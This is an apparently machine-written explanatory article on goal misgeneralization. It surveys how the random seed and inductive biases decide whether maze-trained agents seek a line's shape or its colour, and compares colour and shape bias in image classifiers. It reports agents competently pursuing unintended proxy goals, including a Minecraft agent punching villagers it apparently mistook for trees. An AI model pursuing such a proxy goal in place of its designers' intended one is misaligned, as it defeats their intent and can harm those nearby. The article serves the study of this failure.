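# How the random seed affects which proxy goal a trained agent learns

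## How training can leave an agent's goal undecided

In machine learning, a random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices while training a model. Repeating the training with only the seed changed produces a second model that usually scores about as well as the first on the task both learned. Outside that task, the two models can behave differently. If they are agents, meaning programs that take actions in an environment such as a video game, they can appear to have different goals. For example, they may head for different objects when offered the same two. This matters for AI safety because developers mostly check a model under conditions like those of its training, where the two models look alike.

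### Recipes, runs and seeds

The models are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to improve a score. For an image classifier, the score is a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. An agent that learns by reinforcement learning instead gets a reward, a number the environment provides when the agent does what the designer wants. The training algorithm then makes the actions that preceded the reward more likely. It uses only the number, not the designer's reason for giving it.

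A training recipe is everything that defines a training procedure except the seed (the data, the architecture, the reward or loss, and the settings). A training run is one execution of a recipe with one seed, and it produces one trained model.

What the seed changes depends on the training recipe, but it nearly always sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. These were the only two sources of randomness for the language models in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), and each had its own seed. Varying either one alone changed the final loss almost as much as varying both. Over five runs per condition, the standard deviation was about 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Image generators are also trained with random noise, which is a third source of randomness. *The FID Lottery* (2026)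 measures how much such generators vary from run to run. In 24 of its runs, all of these choices were held fixed, so that only rounding effects from running on several processors could differ. The image-quality scores of those runs had a standard deviation of 0.047, compared with 0.438 when everything varied, so most of the variation in these runs came from the seed rather than the hardware.

For agents that learn in games, the seed can also affect which levels they train on. Many experiments on agents use Procgen, a suite of simple video games whose levels come from a generator. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes how a seed determines each level's layout, appearance and starting positions. Two runs of one recipe can therefore train on different mazes from the same generator.

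### The yellow line

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered Procgen's Maze game, in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. They replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze. The agent saw the screen as a small grid of pixels and could move in four directions. Reaching the line gave the agent a reward of 10, the only reward available, and ended the episode. The mazes ranged from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells, with varying layouts and background textures, and training lasted 200 million steps over 100,000 levels.

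The agent then faced mazes that each contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, but no yellow line. This is a cue-conflict test. A cue is any property of the input that a model can use to choose its output, and two cues that had always agreed in training, colour and shape, now pointed to different places. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, excluding mazes where the path to the gem led through the red line. It occasionally got stuck in a corner but otherwise navigated unfamiliar mazes well.

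The 89% counts episodes rather than trained agents, so it measures how consistently an agent chose, not how many agents would choose the same way. The test was also somewhat unfair to the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, later noticed that shrinking the screen image for the agent made line objects vanish about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the gem's advantage may have come from being easier to see, though the first agent they trained without that flaw also preferred the gem.

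The reward did not determine which goal the agent learned, because two different rewards would have been identical in training. Let L be a reward that gives 10 for touching a line of any colour, and Y a reward that gives 10 for touching a yellow object of any shape. Every training maze contains exactly one object, a yellow line, so L(*p*) = Y(*p*) for any path *p* through any training maze. The two rewards therefore agree for every possible policy (the rule that turns what the agent sees into what it does). If the designers had programmed Y instead of L and kept the same seed, the computer would have carried out the same arithmetic and arrived at the same weights. However long training on those mazes continued, "go to lines" and "go to yellow things" would earn the same reward.

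Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define this situation generally as goal-environment ambiguity. Training is ambiguous between its objective U and another objective V if the two have the same set of optimal policies in every condition that training covers. (The maze is a stricter case, since every policy there, good or bad, gets the same score under both objectives.) They then prove a lemma that if a training procedure may output any agent that is optimal in all the training conditions, and V leads to very poor results by the standard of U in some other condition, the procedure may output an agent that pursues V in that condition. The lemma shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is, and it doesn't account for the fact that real training procedures are more likely to produce some of these equally good agents than others.

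A proxy goal is a target that earns full reward in training but differs from what the designer intended, such as "go to yellow things" when the designer wanted lines. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) turned one agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a failure of capability. When they instead paired the same agent with a guide that visited the targets in the wrong order, it followed the guide skilfully while its reward went negative, which is goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also separates goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, where the goal the developer specifies is itself a poor stand-in for the intended one. In the maze, the reward was equally right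 for a designer who wanted lines and for one who wanted yellow things, and the second would have considered the agent's behaviour a success.

"Goal" here means a measured pattern of choice. This follows Shah and colleagues, whose definition does not require an agent to represent the goal internally or desire to reach it. Assuming more would be unsafe because *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds no established method for attributing goals to such systems, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that neither behaviour nor internal states can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness.

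### Many models, one score

The maze is an example of underspecification, a problem that also occurs well outside games. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) considers all the predictors, or functions from inputs to outputs, that a training recipe could return. A predictor's risk is its average loss on cases from the training domain, and F* is a subset of predictors that all have nearly the same low risk. The recipe is underspecified when F* contains many distinct predictors and a training run returns one of them. Testing on held-out data from the same source does not distinguish these predictors, because they all pass. D'Amour and colleagues exposed the differences with stress tests on other kinds of data.

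They illustrate the idea with a simple epidemic model that has two unknowns, the infection rate β and the length of the illness D. In the early weeks, almost everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore reveal very little beyond that difference. An infection rate of 0.3 per day with an illness of 5 days gives growth of 0.1 per day, and so does a rate of 0.2 with an illness of 10 days. But an early patient infects β × D others, which is 1.5 people in the first case and 2 in the second. If nobody intervenes, the epidemics eventually reach about 58% and 80% of the population. A program that fits β and D by gradient descent adjusts them step by step from some starting values until they fit the data well. It stops at a good pair near where it began, so the starting values determine its forecast.

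Training can leave the goal undecided even when two goals earn only nearly the same reward. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small grid, where it could also pick up shields to protect itself from monsters that chased it. Episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for almost all of that time, so an agent that always went for shields did about as well as one that went for them only when it needed them. The two goals could in principle be distinguished from the training data, since apples earned reward and shields never did. But in 200-step episodes, the agent kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not.

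More varied training data can thus separate goals that would otherwise fit equally well. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents learned to run to the right-hand end of a level, where the coin had always been during training, and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. When the coin was placed at random in 2% of the training levels, agents ignored it much less often. This approach requires someone to think of the rival cue before training.

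When several solutions fit the training data equally well, something other than the data must select one from F*. One candidate is inductive bias, a learning procedure's tendency to favour some of these solutions over others. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) traces the idea to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the training examples, and proved that a learner without any bias can do no better than memorize. A learner therefore needs some bias, which becomes a problem when it conflicts with the designer's intention.

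*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the example of fitting a high-order polynomial to points that lie on a straight line. Infinitely many wiggly curves also pass through all the points. Adding a penalty to the loss on each coefficient that grows with the order of its term favors low-order terms, so the fit is the straight line. One such penalty is the sum of γ^j × w_j² over all orders j, where γ is greater than 1 and w_j is the coefficient of x^j. If the misfit term is the usual squared error, this loss has exactly one minimum, so the result doesn't depend on where the fitting starts, unlike in the epidemic example, where the starting point determined the result.

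### Two senses of "arbitrary"

Those two examples differ in what happens when someone trains the model again, a difference that the word "arbitrary" tends to hide. D'Amour and colleagues describe an underspecified recipe as returning an arbitrary member of F*. Shah and colleagues write that which of two equally good models training produces depends on inductive biases and on random effects such as the initial weights. Both statements are true, but retraining with a new seed changes the random effects and leaves the inductive biases the same.

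A learned preference can be arbitrary in two senses. It can have no basis in the designer's intention. For example, wanting an agent to seek lines gives no reason for it to prefer yellow gems. A preference can also be seed-dependent, meaning that it changes when only the seed changes. The polynomial's straight line is not seed-dependent, even if the designer wanted a curve. An agent can likewise learn the same unintended preference in every run.

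Both patterns appear in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which trained 270 small language-model-style networks to sort strings of parentheses into valid and invalid. Every training string fitted both a counting rule (valid if the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match) and a nesting rule (valid if the parentheses nest properly). The researchers trained 15 networks for each of 18 combinations of settings, using five seeds for the initial weights and three for the data order. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. The researchers then tested them on strings with matching numbers in the wrong order, such as a closing parenthesis followed by an opening one. Single-layer networks trained with weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) all followed the counting rule, whatever the seed. Among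 networks with two or three layers, some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule, depending on the settings and the seed.

Someone who wants the network to learn nesting has to change the single-layer recipe, because it produces the wrong rule with every seed. With a deeper network, another seed might be enough. One can't tell from the task alone which rule is "simpler" and therefore which rule training favours. Li and colleagues found that weight decay pushed networks with one or three layers towards counting and networks with two layers towards nesting.

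Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each of their experiments was "consistent across multiple random seeds", which suggests that the preference for the yellow gem reflects a stable bias towards colour. This bias could arise because colour is present in the raw pixels, while a network has to learn to detect shape. But they don't say how many seeds they used, and a handful of runs is weak evidence of stability. If one run in five produced the opposite preference, three runs would still all favour colour about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). When Ramanauskas and Şimşek retrained agents in a simplified maze, they found that changing the seed alone could change the preference.

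## A thousand maze agents trained to reach a line

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested whether agents trained on the yellow line go for the gem because colour is easier to learn than shape. They trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze, tested them in over 10 million episodes, and arrived at a different explanation. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. They argue that each agent learned to find the line mainly through one of these grids, and that which one varied by chance between training runs. Relying on one grid can look like a preference for colour in one test and for shape in another.

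### Simplifying the maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first ran the original code with the original settings, and agents from several seeds again went for the yellow gem. But the game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a maze 25 cells wide, a cell ends up two or three pixels across, and an object can disappear. The line disappeared about half the time, so in many tests the agent could not have seen it. They therefore consider the original evidence "relatively weak". They add that the yellow line must often have been invisible in training too, which might have taught the agent a search routine such as following the left-hand wall. The colours were also flawed, because the line and the gem were slightly different yellows and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

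The new maze is always 5 by 5 cells with no padding around it, so each cell is about 13 pixels wide even in the shrunken picture, enough to tell a line from a gem. The objects come in eight pure colours, one for each way of setting red, green and blue to either 0 or the maximum of 255. The mazes have no dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. In the test mazes, touching either object ends the episode, and the two objects give different rewards, so it is easy to record automatically which one the agent reached first.

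A training run in this maze took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 40 hours in the original. A hundred runs therefore needed about 67 processor hours instead of 4,000, and the whole study depends on this reduction. However, the agents learned in a very plain world, so their behaviour is limited evidence of how agents would behave in richer ones.

### Measuring preference and capability

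Every agent in a comparison was tested on the same 1,000 mazes, which were held out from training and contained two objects each. An agent's preference for an object is the share of mazes in which it reached that object first. Its capability is measured by the mean length of its episodes, in steps. A trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object in these small mazes, and an agent that moves at random needs about 96.

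The share of mazes in which an agent reaches the gem first has to be read together with its episode lengths. An agent moving at random and a skilful agent with no preference should both reach the gem first in roughly half the mazes, and only the episode lengths distinguish them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek were looking for a pair of agents that both finish quickly but go to different objects, because two such agents are both competent and have different goals.

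They point out a weakness of the mean. Suppose an agent reaches an object in 4 steps in 60% of the mazes and gets stuck in the other 40% until the episode ends at 500 steps. Its mean is then about 200, worse than random, even though it navigates well most of the time. They report that such cases were rare. A short episode also doesn't prove that the agent was heading for something it could see. When both objects were invisible, some agents still finished in 38 steps on average, so they must have had a way of searching that beats wandering, though nobody has worked out what it was.

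Episode length measures the time to reach either object, so it can't show which one the agent was trying to reach. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) handles the same problem by also scoring agents on the suspected proxy goal. In one of its environments, a mouse collects keys to open chests, and the test mazes that separate the intended goal from the proxy have at most three reachable chests. A mouse carrying more than three keys is therefore probably giving key collection too much weight rather than just being bad at mazes.

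An agent that pursues only one object doesn't always reach it first, because in a 5 by 5 maze the other object is often on the way. To measure how often, Ramanauskas and Şimşek put an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent could not seek or avoid the invisible object, but stepped on it first about 20% of the time. They therefore treat reaching an object first 80% of the time as a full preference for it, and 20% as a full preference for the other object.

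If an agent heads for object A in a fraction *q* of the mazes and for object B in the rest, it will reach A first in about 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q* of them. A measured share of 65% therefore corresponds to choosing A three times out of four. A share well above 80% suggests that the agent is steering around the other object. Some agents trained on a red line chose it over a blue or green line more than 80% of the time, and the suggested reason is that they mistook the other lines for walls.

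The 80% is a rough figure because it comes from testing a single agent, and it applies only to these small mazes. It also means that a preference measured here can't be compared directly with the 89% measured by Langosco and colleagues, who left out mazes with a blocked route.

### One hundred agents and three lines

The first population was 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line in mazes with the game's usual textured backgrounds. Each trained for 10 million steps, and only the seed differed. Each was then tested with a yellow gem and a line of another colour.

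When the line was red, as in the original experiment, most agents went efficiently to the gem. Several had no preference but were just as quick. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem, mostly without losing capability. When the line was blue, the agents favoured the gem again, but some took far longer to reach either object.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek name each agent after its random seed. Agent-3016 goes to the green line, while Agent-3472 goes to the yellow gem. Both are fully capable and were trained with the same code, maze generator and reward. A designer who wanted agents to reach lines and tested them with a green line would approve the first agent and reject the second.

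The results for the red and green lines come from the same 100 agents. The agents behave fairly uniformly with a red line, which could reasonably be explained by a stable bias towards colour, but their behaviour with a green line shows that they learned different things. This matters for the original claim that the behaviour was consistent across seeds, because agreement between seeds on one test only shows that the agents behave alike with those two objects.

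It is also hard to see why a change from red to green should matter if the choice is between "yellow things" and "lines", since both test objects are lines and neither is yellow.

### How a colour channel can look like a taste for shape

The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, the red, green and blue colour channels. A yellow pixel is 255 in the red and green channels and 0 in the blue. On a black background, where all three channels are 0, a yellow line therefore appears in both the red and green channels but not in the blue. Either channel is enough to locate the line, so an agent that used only one of them would earn full reward.

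A red line appears only in the red channel and a green line only in the green channel. A yellow line appears in both, so removing it from one channel leaves a line of the other channel's color. Two hypothetical agents, each using only one channel, would have the following information in the tests.

| Objects in the maze | Agent using only the red channel | Agent using only the green channel |
|---|---|---|
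| Red line and yellow gem | Both are visible, and the line looks just as it did in training | Only the gem is visible |
| Green line and yellow gem | Only the gem is visible | Both are visible, and the line looks just as it did in training |
| Red line and green line | Only the red line is visible | Only the green line is visible |

The agent in the last column would go to the gem when the alternative is a red line, and an observer would conclude that it had learned "yellow". When the alternative is a green line, it would probably go to the line, and the observer would conclude that it had learned "line". The agent finds the goal the same way in both mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek proposed that their population divided because the agents that preferred the green line were using mainly the green channel, and those that preferred the gem were using mainly the red one.

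Shape still matters to some extent. When a green-channel agent faces a green line and a yellow gem, both objects are equally bright in the only channel it uses. An agent looking only for brightness should have no preference, so one that favours the line must also have learned something about the pattern of pixels. The channel therefore determines which objects the agent can compare, and some sensitivity to shape probably explains its preference when both are visible.

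The account also fits the first population only partly. An agent that uses the red channel should prefer the gem to a green line, but it should also prefer a red line to the gem, and hardly any of these agents preferred the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the backgrounds were the cause. The game's textures are not evenly distributed over the three channels, so a line may stand out more in one channel than in another. Textures also make the missing blue informative, because a yellow line appears in the blue channel as a dark stroke on a lighter background. An agent might instead respond only when red and green are both present, which is close to detecting yellow itself. Such an agent would choose the gem over either line, so Agent-3472's choice of the gem over the green line is as consistent with this explanation as with use of the red channel.

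### Black backgrounds and the regression

To remove the effect of the textures, the researchers trained a second population of 100 agents on the yellow line with black backgrounds and tested each one on 14 pairings of objects. The results for the red line and the green line against the gem were now much more alike, as expected if the textures had caused the difference. Another 100 agents trained on the yellow line with plain grey backgrounds showed no such asymmetry either, though many more of them lost capability. Changing the background changed how common each preference was, which suggests that the training recipe sets the probability of each preference and the seed determines which one a particular agent learns.

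The clearest evidence that agents differ in their use of the channels comes from mazes with a red line and a green line. The lines have the same shape, so shape can't explain a preference for either. The second population split roughly evenly between them, and many agents had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels. Agents that preferred the red line lost some capability in this test, unlike those that preferred the green line, possibly because of the colours of the walls or the mouse.

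If the channels also explain the original result, then an agent's choice between two lines should predict its choice between a line and a gem. According to the table, an agent using the green channel goes to the green line rather than the red one, and to the yellow gem rather than the red line. An agent using the red channel goes to the red line in both cases. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used linear regression on the 100 agents to measure how well an agent's preference for the green line over the red line predicts its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. The R² was 0.56 (a correlation of about 0.75), so the first preference accounts for 56% of the variation between agents in the second. They call the relationship reasonably strong but less robust than they expected.

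Sampling error is too small to account for the unexplained 44%. Over 1,000 mazes, the error in an agent's measured preference is at most about 1.6 percentage points, and the agents differed by tens of points. Some of the 44% may come from fitting a straight line to shares that level off near 20% and 80%, but much of it probably reflects real differences that the channel account leaves out.

On the other hand, the 56% may slightly overstate the support for the account, because the red line is an option in both tests. Anything that makes an agent avoid red lines, such as mistaking them for part of a wall, will raise both of its scores, even if it has nothing to do with which channel the agent uses to find its goal. Tests with no object in common would be less likely to support the account by accident, and so would checking which channel the networks' first layers respond to.

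The account does not fully explain Agent-8894, which prefers the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Its preference for the green line over the red one should make it a green-channel agent, but a green-channel agent should ignore the red line and go to the gem. The paper suggests that this agent did learn about shape, and that it has a preference for green but a stronger one for lines. If so, the recipe can produce an agent that seeks lines more or less as a designer might have wanted, depending on the seed.

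A more puzzling result came from 100 agents that had learned to reach a red line on a black background. A red line is visible only in the red channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralization. They then gave these agents a choice between a yellow line and a red gem. The yellow line looks identical to the training goal in the red channel, so an agent using that channel should go to the line, but about half of the agents pursued the gem.

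They say they don't know how to explain this. One guess is that agents also react to what appears in channels that never contained a goal. The yellow line differs from the training goal only because it also appears in the green channel, and in training only the mouse and parts of the maze had any green in them. These same agents appeared to steer around green and blue lines as if they were walls. If some of them avoid green in the same way, they would avoid the yellow line too. The learned preference would then be a mixture of attraction and avoidance rather than a simple choice of channel.

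### The white line and the outliers

The third and largest population consisted of 512 agents trained to reach a white line on a black background. White has the maximum value in all three color channels, so an agent can rely on any one channel, any two, or all three. That makes seven possible combinations, compared with three for yellow. Each agent took 11 two-object tests of 1,000 mazes each, and every test measured a preference and a capability, giving 22 numbers per agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then searched these results for unusual agents, using clustering and outlier-detection programs as well as simple sorting.

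Many of the results make sense in terms of colour channels. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 have no preference between the white line they trained on and a yellow line, as expected if they ignore blue, the only channel in which the two lines differ. Agent-410 and Agent-1278 very strongly prefer blue lines. Agent-2505 has no colour preference and is highly capable in every test, so it can apparently use whichever channels the object appears in. Agent-9986 also has no colour preference, but it does much worse when an object appears in a single channel, as if it needed the object to appear in more than one.

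The paper gives the most attention to Agent-439, the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. It is the opposite of Agent-8894 in that it gives up the right shape for a better match in colour. An agent that used only the blue channel would behave in exactly this way, because the yellow line would be invisible to it. This may fully explain Agent-439's behaviour, although the paper doesn't offer this explanation. But if training picked each of the three channels with equal probability, blue-only agents would be common, and only one agent behaved like this. The choice of channel can be arbitrary from the designer's point of view even if some channels are much more likely to be picked than others.

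Other agents behave in odd ways that the channels don't obviously explain. Agent-2875 performs worse than random when both lines are a single primary colour, and it markedly prefers purple lines. Agent-9510 loses much of its capability when a maze contains two white lines, although its goal throughout training was a white line. Agent-1983, a red-line agent, slightly prefers a blue line to a red gem and pursues blue lines competently, even though none of its training goals contained any blue.

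A search of 512 agents on 22 measures is bound to turn up some oddities. Agent-6406 appeared to have a circular preference, for cyan over yellow, yellow over purple and purple over cyan, but all its shares were between 45% and 50%, and the authors dismiss the result as almost certainly a statistical artefact. A strong preference in a capable agent, like that of Agent-439, is too large to dismiss this way. However, one case in 512 gives only a rough idea of how often such agents arise.

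### How much the seed explains

The experiments show that two runs of the same training setup can produce competent agents that go to different objects, but they provide less evidence about why. The seed fixed both the network's initial weights and the mazes the agent trained on, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek never varied one without the other. Some initial networks may respond more strongly to green, or the first few mazes in which an agent found the line may have made one channel more useful than another. An agent that needs 4 steps per maze gets through a great many mazes in 10 million steps, so if the mazes do have an effect, it more likely comes from their order early in training than from the overall mix.

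Pairing each initial network with each data order, as Li and colleagues did, would separate the effects of the two. In reinforcement learning the separation would be incomplete, because an agent's early behaviour affects what it experiences next, so a small difference in the weights soon becomes a difference in the data.

A new seed can switch an agent from colour to shape, as Agent-3016 and Agent-3472 show. But because many agents are indifferent, the difference is often between an agent with a definite preference and one without. An agent that goes to each object in half of the mazes may be choosing at random, or it may be following a definite rule, such as going to whichever object is nearer.

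*Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, by Dorn, Alex and Krueger, gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and the choice between them was "often inexplicable". They propose that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues. One could check this in the maze data. All the agents in a population faced the same 1,000 mazes, so if the indifferent ones follow a rule about distance or position, they should tend to go to the same object in the same maze.

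The most serious doubt, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge, is that the maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything that generalizes in a meaningful way. They expect more complex agents that work from images to show a real preference between colour and shape. An agent that only sees one bright object on a black background has little need for a concept of a line. Pure colours that fall into only one or two channels are also rare in photographs, so the specific mechanism may not matter much outside this game. Still, agents could find the goal in several equally good ways during training, and those from different runs learned different ones.

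*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group at the University of Bath, studied a far larger agent called VPT. This network has 250 million parameters and learned to play Minecraft from 70,000 hours of human play, then from reinforcement learning. VPT normally begins by chopping down a tree. The researchers placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and penned it in. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, apparently mistaking it for a tree trunk. So a much more capable agent, trained on much richer images, can still identify its target by colour and surroundings. There was only one VPT to test, so the experiment can't show whether another seed would have led to the same mistake.

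When VPT stood at an equal distance from two such villagers, it went to the left one in about half of roughly 100 attempts and to the right one in most of the others. A single trained agent can thus behave differently in identical situations, because it draws its actions at random from a set of probabilities. Anyone who compared two seeds on a few episodes each could easily mistake this variation for a difference in goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek avoid this mistake by averaging over 1,000 mazes per agent.

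Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of their study by the end of 2026. The closest later experiment found the opposite bias, with shape generally influencing the agents' choices more than colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in 8 by 8 mazes to reach crosses, diamonds, plus signs or rings in red, blue or black, then offered them pairs of objects. The cross had the strongest influence of any feature, and black, also the wall colour, had the weakest.

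The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the training setups differ in many ways. Brown and Young used a different network, larger images and several distinctive shapes, and none of their goals had a compound colour like yellow, which an agent can find through either of two colour channels. They attribute the stronger role of shape in their results to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. Their results make it unlikely that maze agents have a general bias towards colour. However, they trained each agent with only one seed, so it is unknown how far the preference for shape would survive a change of seed. They argue that the symmetries among their many combinations of goals serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. That is reasonable for an average over all the agents, but the symmetries don't show whether a second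 agent trained on red crosses would have made the same choices as the first.

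## Colour against shape in image classifiers

Brown and Young attributed the stronger role of shape in their mazes to the biases of convolutional networks. However, image classifiers built from such networks do not always prefer shape. They grouped objects by shape in one well-known experiment but relied on colour in two others. The results also seem to conflict on whether the seed matters. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how useful each cue was in training and what the test images contained.

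### A test from child psychology

Children who learn a new word for an object tend to extend it to things of the same shape rather than the same colour or size. Psychologists test this by naming an object and asking which of several others has the same name. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the test for Inception, a convolutional network trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. Each test item had three pictures: a probe object, an object of the same shape in another colour, and an object of the same colour in another shape. In one item, the probe was a silver tuning fork, the shape match was a black tuning fork and the colour match was a silver guitar capo.

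The test doesn't require the network to have been trained to recognise any of these objects. Ritter and colleagues recorded the activity of the network's last layer for all three pictures and gave the probe the label of the match whose activity was closer to its own. The shape bias, B_s, is the fraction of probes that receive the shape match's label. A value of 1 means that probes always receive the shape match's label, 0 means that they always receive the colour match's label, and 0.5 means that there is no overall preference.

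The researchers used two sets of triples. The first came from a psychology laboratory and had 50 triples, made from 10 groups of objects, each photographed on five backgrounds. The second had 30 triples of objects on white backgrounds, which one of the researchers found through an image search in about two days. A single pretrained Inception network had a shape bias of 0.68 on the first set and 0.97 on the second.

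The researchers then trained 15 Inception networks from different initial weights. At the end of training, the average shape bias was 0.628 (standard deviation 0.049) on the laboratory set and 0.958 (standard deviation 0.037) on the other set. All 15 networks had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, and accuracy did not predict shape bias (correlations of 0.15 and −0.06, neither statistically significant).

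All 15 networks favoured shape and differed only in how often, though Ritter and colleagues call this variation large and write of "qualitatively different solutions". One standard deviation is about two and a half triples out of 50 on the laboratory set, and about one out of 30 on the other. If all the networks had the same tendency towards shape and chance settled each triple separately, their scores would have standard deviations of about 0.068 and 0.037, at least as large as those observed. This calculation is rough, because triples differ in difficulty and the same objects recur on several backgrounds. Still, the variation could come from borderline triples that networks match by shape in some runs and by colour in others. If the networks that scored highest on one set also scored highest on the other, that would be better evidence of a general difference between seeds.

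A single network's shape bias fluctuated by up to three standard deviations during training, so some of the difference between two finished networks may come from when their training stopped. The average bias on the laboratory set was 0.448 at the start of training, slightly towards colour, but a preference for shape appeared long before accuracy levelled off.

A network's bias can also carry over into models that use it. The researchers used Inception networks to supply the input for Matching Networks, which learn to label a new image after seeing one example. Each of the 45 Matching Networks had about the same shape bias as the Inception network that supplied its input, and further training didn't change this.

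### Making two cues equally reliable

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built images in which colour and shape were equally good guides to the label, which ImageNet was not designed to provide. Each image showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours, filled with one of ten textures, at a random position and angle. In one experiment, two of the three properties always went together. For instance, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could learn the labels perfectly from either shape or colour. The third property varied independently of the label.

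The experiments used decoding to measure what a network had learned, which means freezing the trained network and fitting a simple linear classifier to predict the colour, shape or texture from its internal activity. When colour and shape both predicted the label, colour was much easier to decode. When shape and texture both predicted it, shape was easier. Both results held in AlexNet and ResNet-50, two convolutional networks with different designs.

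The networks showed the same order before any training. A linear classifier could decode colour almost perfectly from the upper convolutional layers of a randomly initialised network, with shape next and texture last. Training then widened the gap. In some layers, the property the network favoured less became harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted every label. One proposed reason is gradient starvation, in which a feature learned early removes the error that would have driven the network to learn others.

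These results provide little evidence about seeds, because Hermann and Lampinen gave their vision networks fixed initial weights. They repeated the training on different splits of the images, which shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular split. If a network comes to prefer whichever property is easiest to read from it before training, a new seed could in principle change the preference by changing which property that is. That seems unlikely for colour and shape, which differed greatly in how easy they were to read before training, but more plausible for two properties that are almost equally easy to read.

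Decoding also doesn't show which cue a network would follow if the two disagreed. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report colour, shape and texture at once, using 32 seeds. Colour was the easiest to learn. Yet shape accounted for more of the variation in internal activity than colour in ResNets, while colour accounted for more in convolutional networks without shortcut connections. A property can therefore be prominent inside a network for reasons that have little to do with how easily the network learned it or how well it uses it.

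### The diagonal dataset

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested directly which cues networks choose. They divided each cue into the same number of categories, L. With two cues, the combinations form a grid, with colours as rows and shapes as columns. A diagonal dataset contains only the cells where the row and column numbers match, so the first colour always appears with the first shape, and so on. Each cue then predicts the label perfectly. They held back the other cells for testing.

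Suppose a network is trained on images with three labels, and each label has its own size, shape and colour. Every image with label 1 is small, every one with label 2 is a triangle and every one with label 3 is blue. The network is then shown a small blue triangle, a combination that never occurred in training. All three labels are consistent with the training data, but answering 1 would show that the network used size, 2 that it used shape and 3 that it used colour.

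One image can't establish a general preference, so the researchers calculate an unbiased accuracy for each cue. For cue *k*, this is the average, over all L^K combinations of the K cues, of the probability that the network's answer matches the category of cue *k*:

acc_k = (1/L^K) × Σ Pr[answer = category of cue *k*]

The example has 27 combinations. A network that uses only colour has an unbiased accuracy of 100% for colour. Its unbiased accuracy for shape is 33.3%, because the shape belongs to the same class as the colour in 9 of the 27 combinations. A cue therefore gets a score of one in L when the network ignores it in favour of another, and no network can score 100% on two cues.

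Scimeca and colleagues applied this to images of simple coloured shapes on a black background. The cues were colour, size, shape and orientation, each with three categories. They trained a fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), each from 10 random initializations. Colour scored near 100% in all three. The other cues stayed at 33.3% in the fully connected network and the transformer, while the ResNet also picked up a little of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The error bars across initializations were small. When the researchers removed colour from the matched cues, size became dominant.

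The preferences were weaker on photographs of faces, where the cues were ethnicity, gender and age. All three kinds of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated. The fully connected network varied somewhat more between runs, but the ranking stayed the same. Since none of the three cues could account for the networks' perfect accuracy on the diagonal images, Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. Their test can only detect a preference for cues that the researcher has thought to vary.

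### Simple cues and the space of solutions

To explain why ten random starting points all lead to colour, Scimeca and colleagues look at parameter space, the space of all possible settings of a network's weights. Many settings fit the diagonal data perfectly, some by using colour and others by using shape. If the colour settings take up far more of the space, training is more likely to end in one of them.

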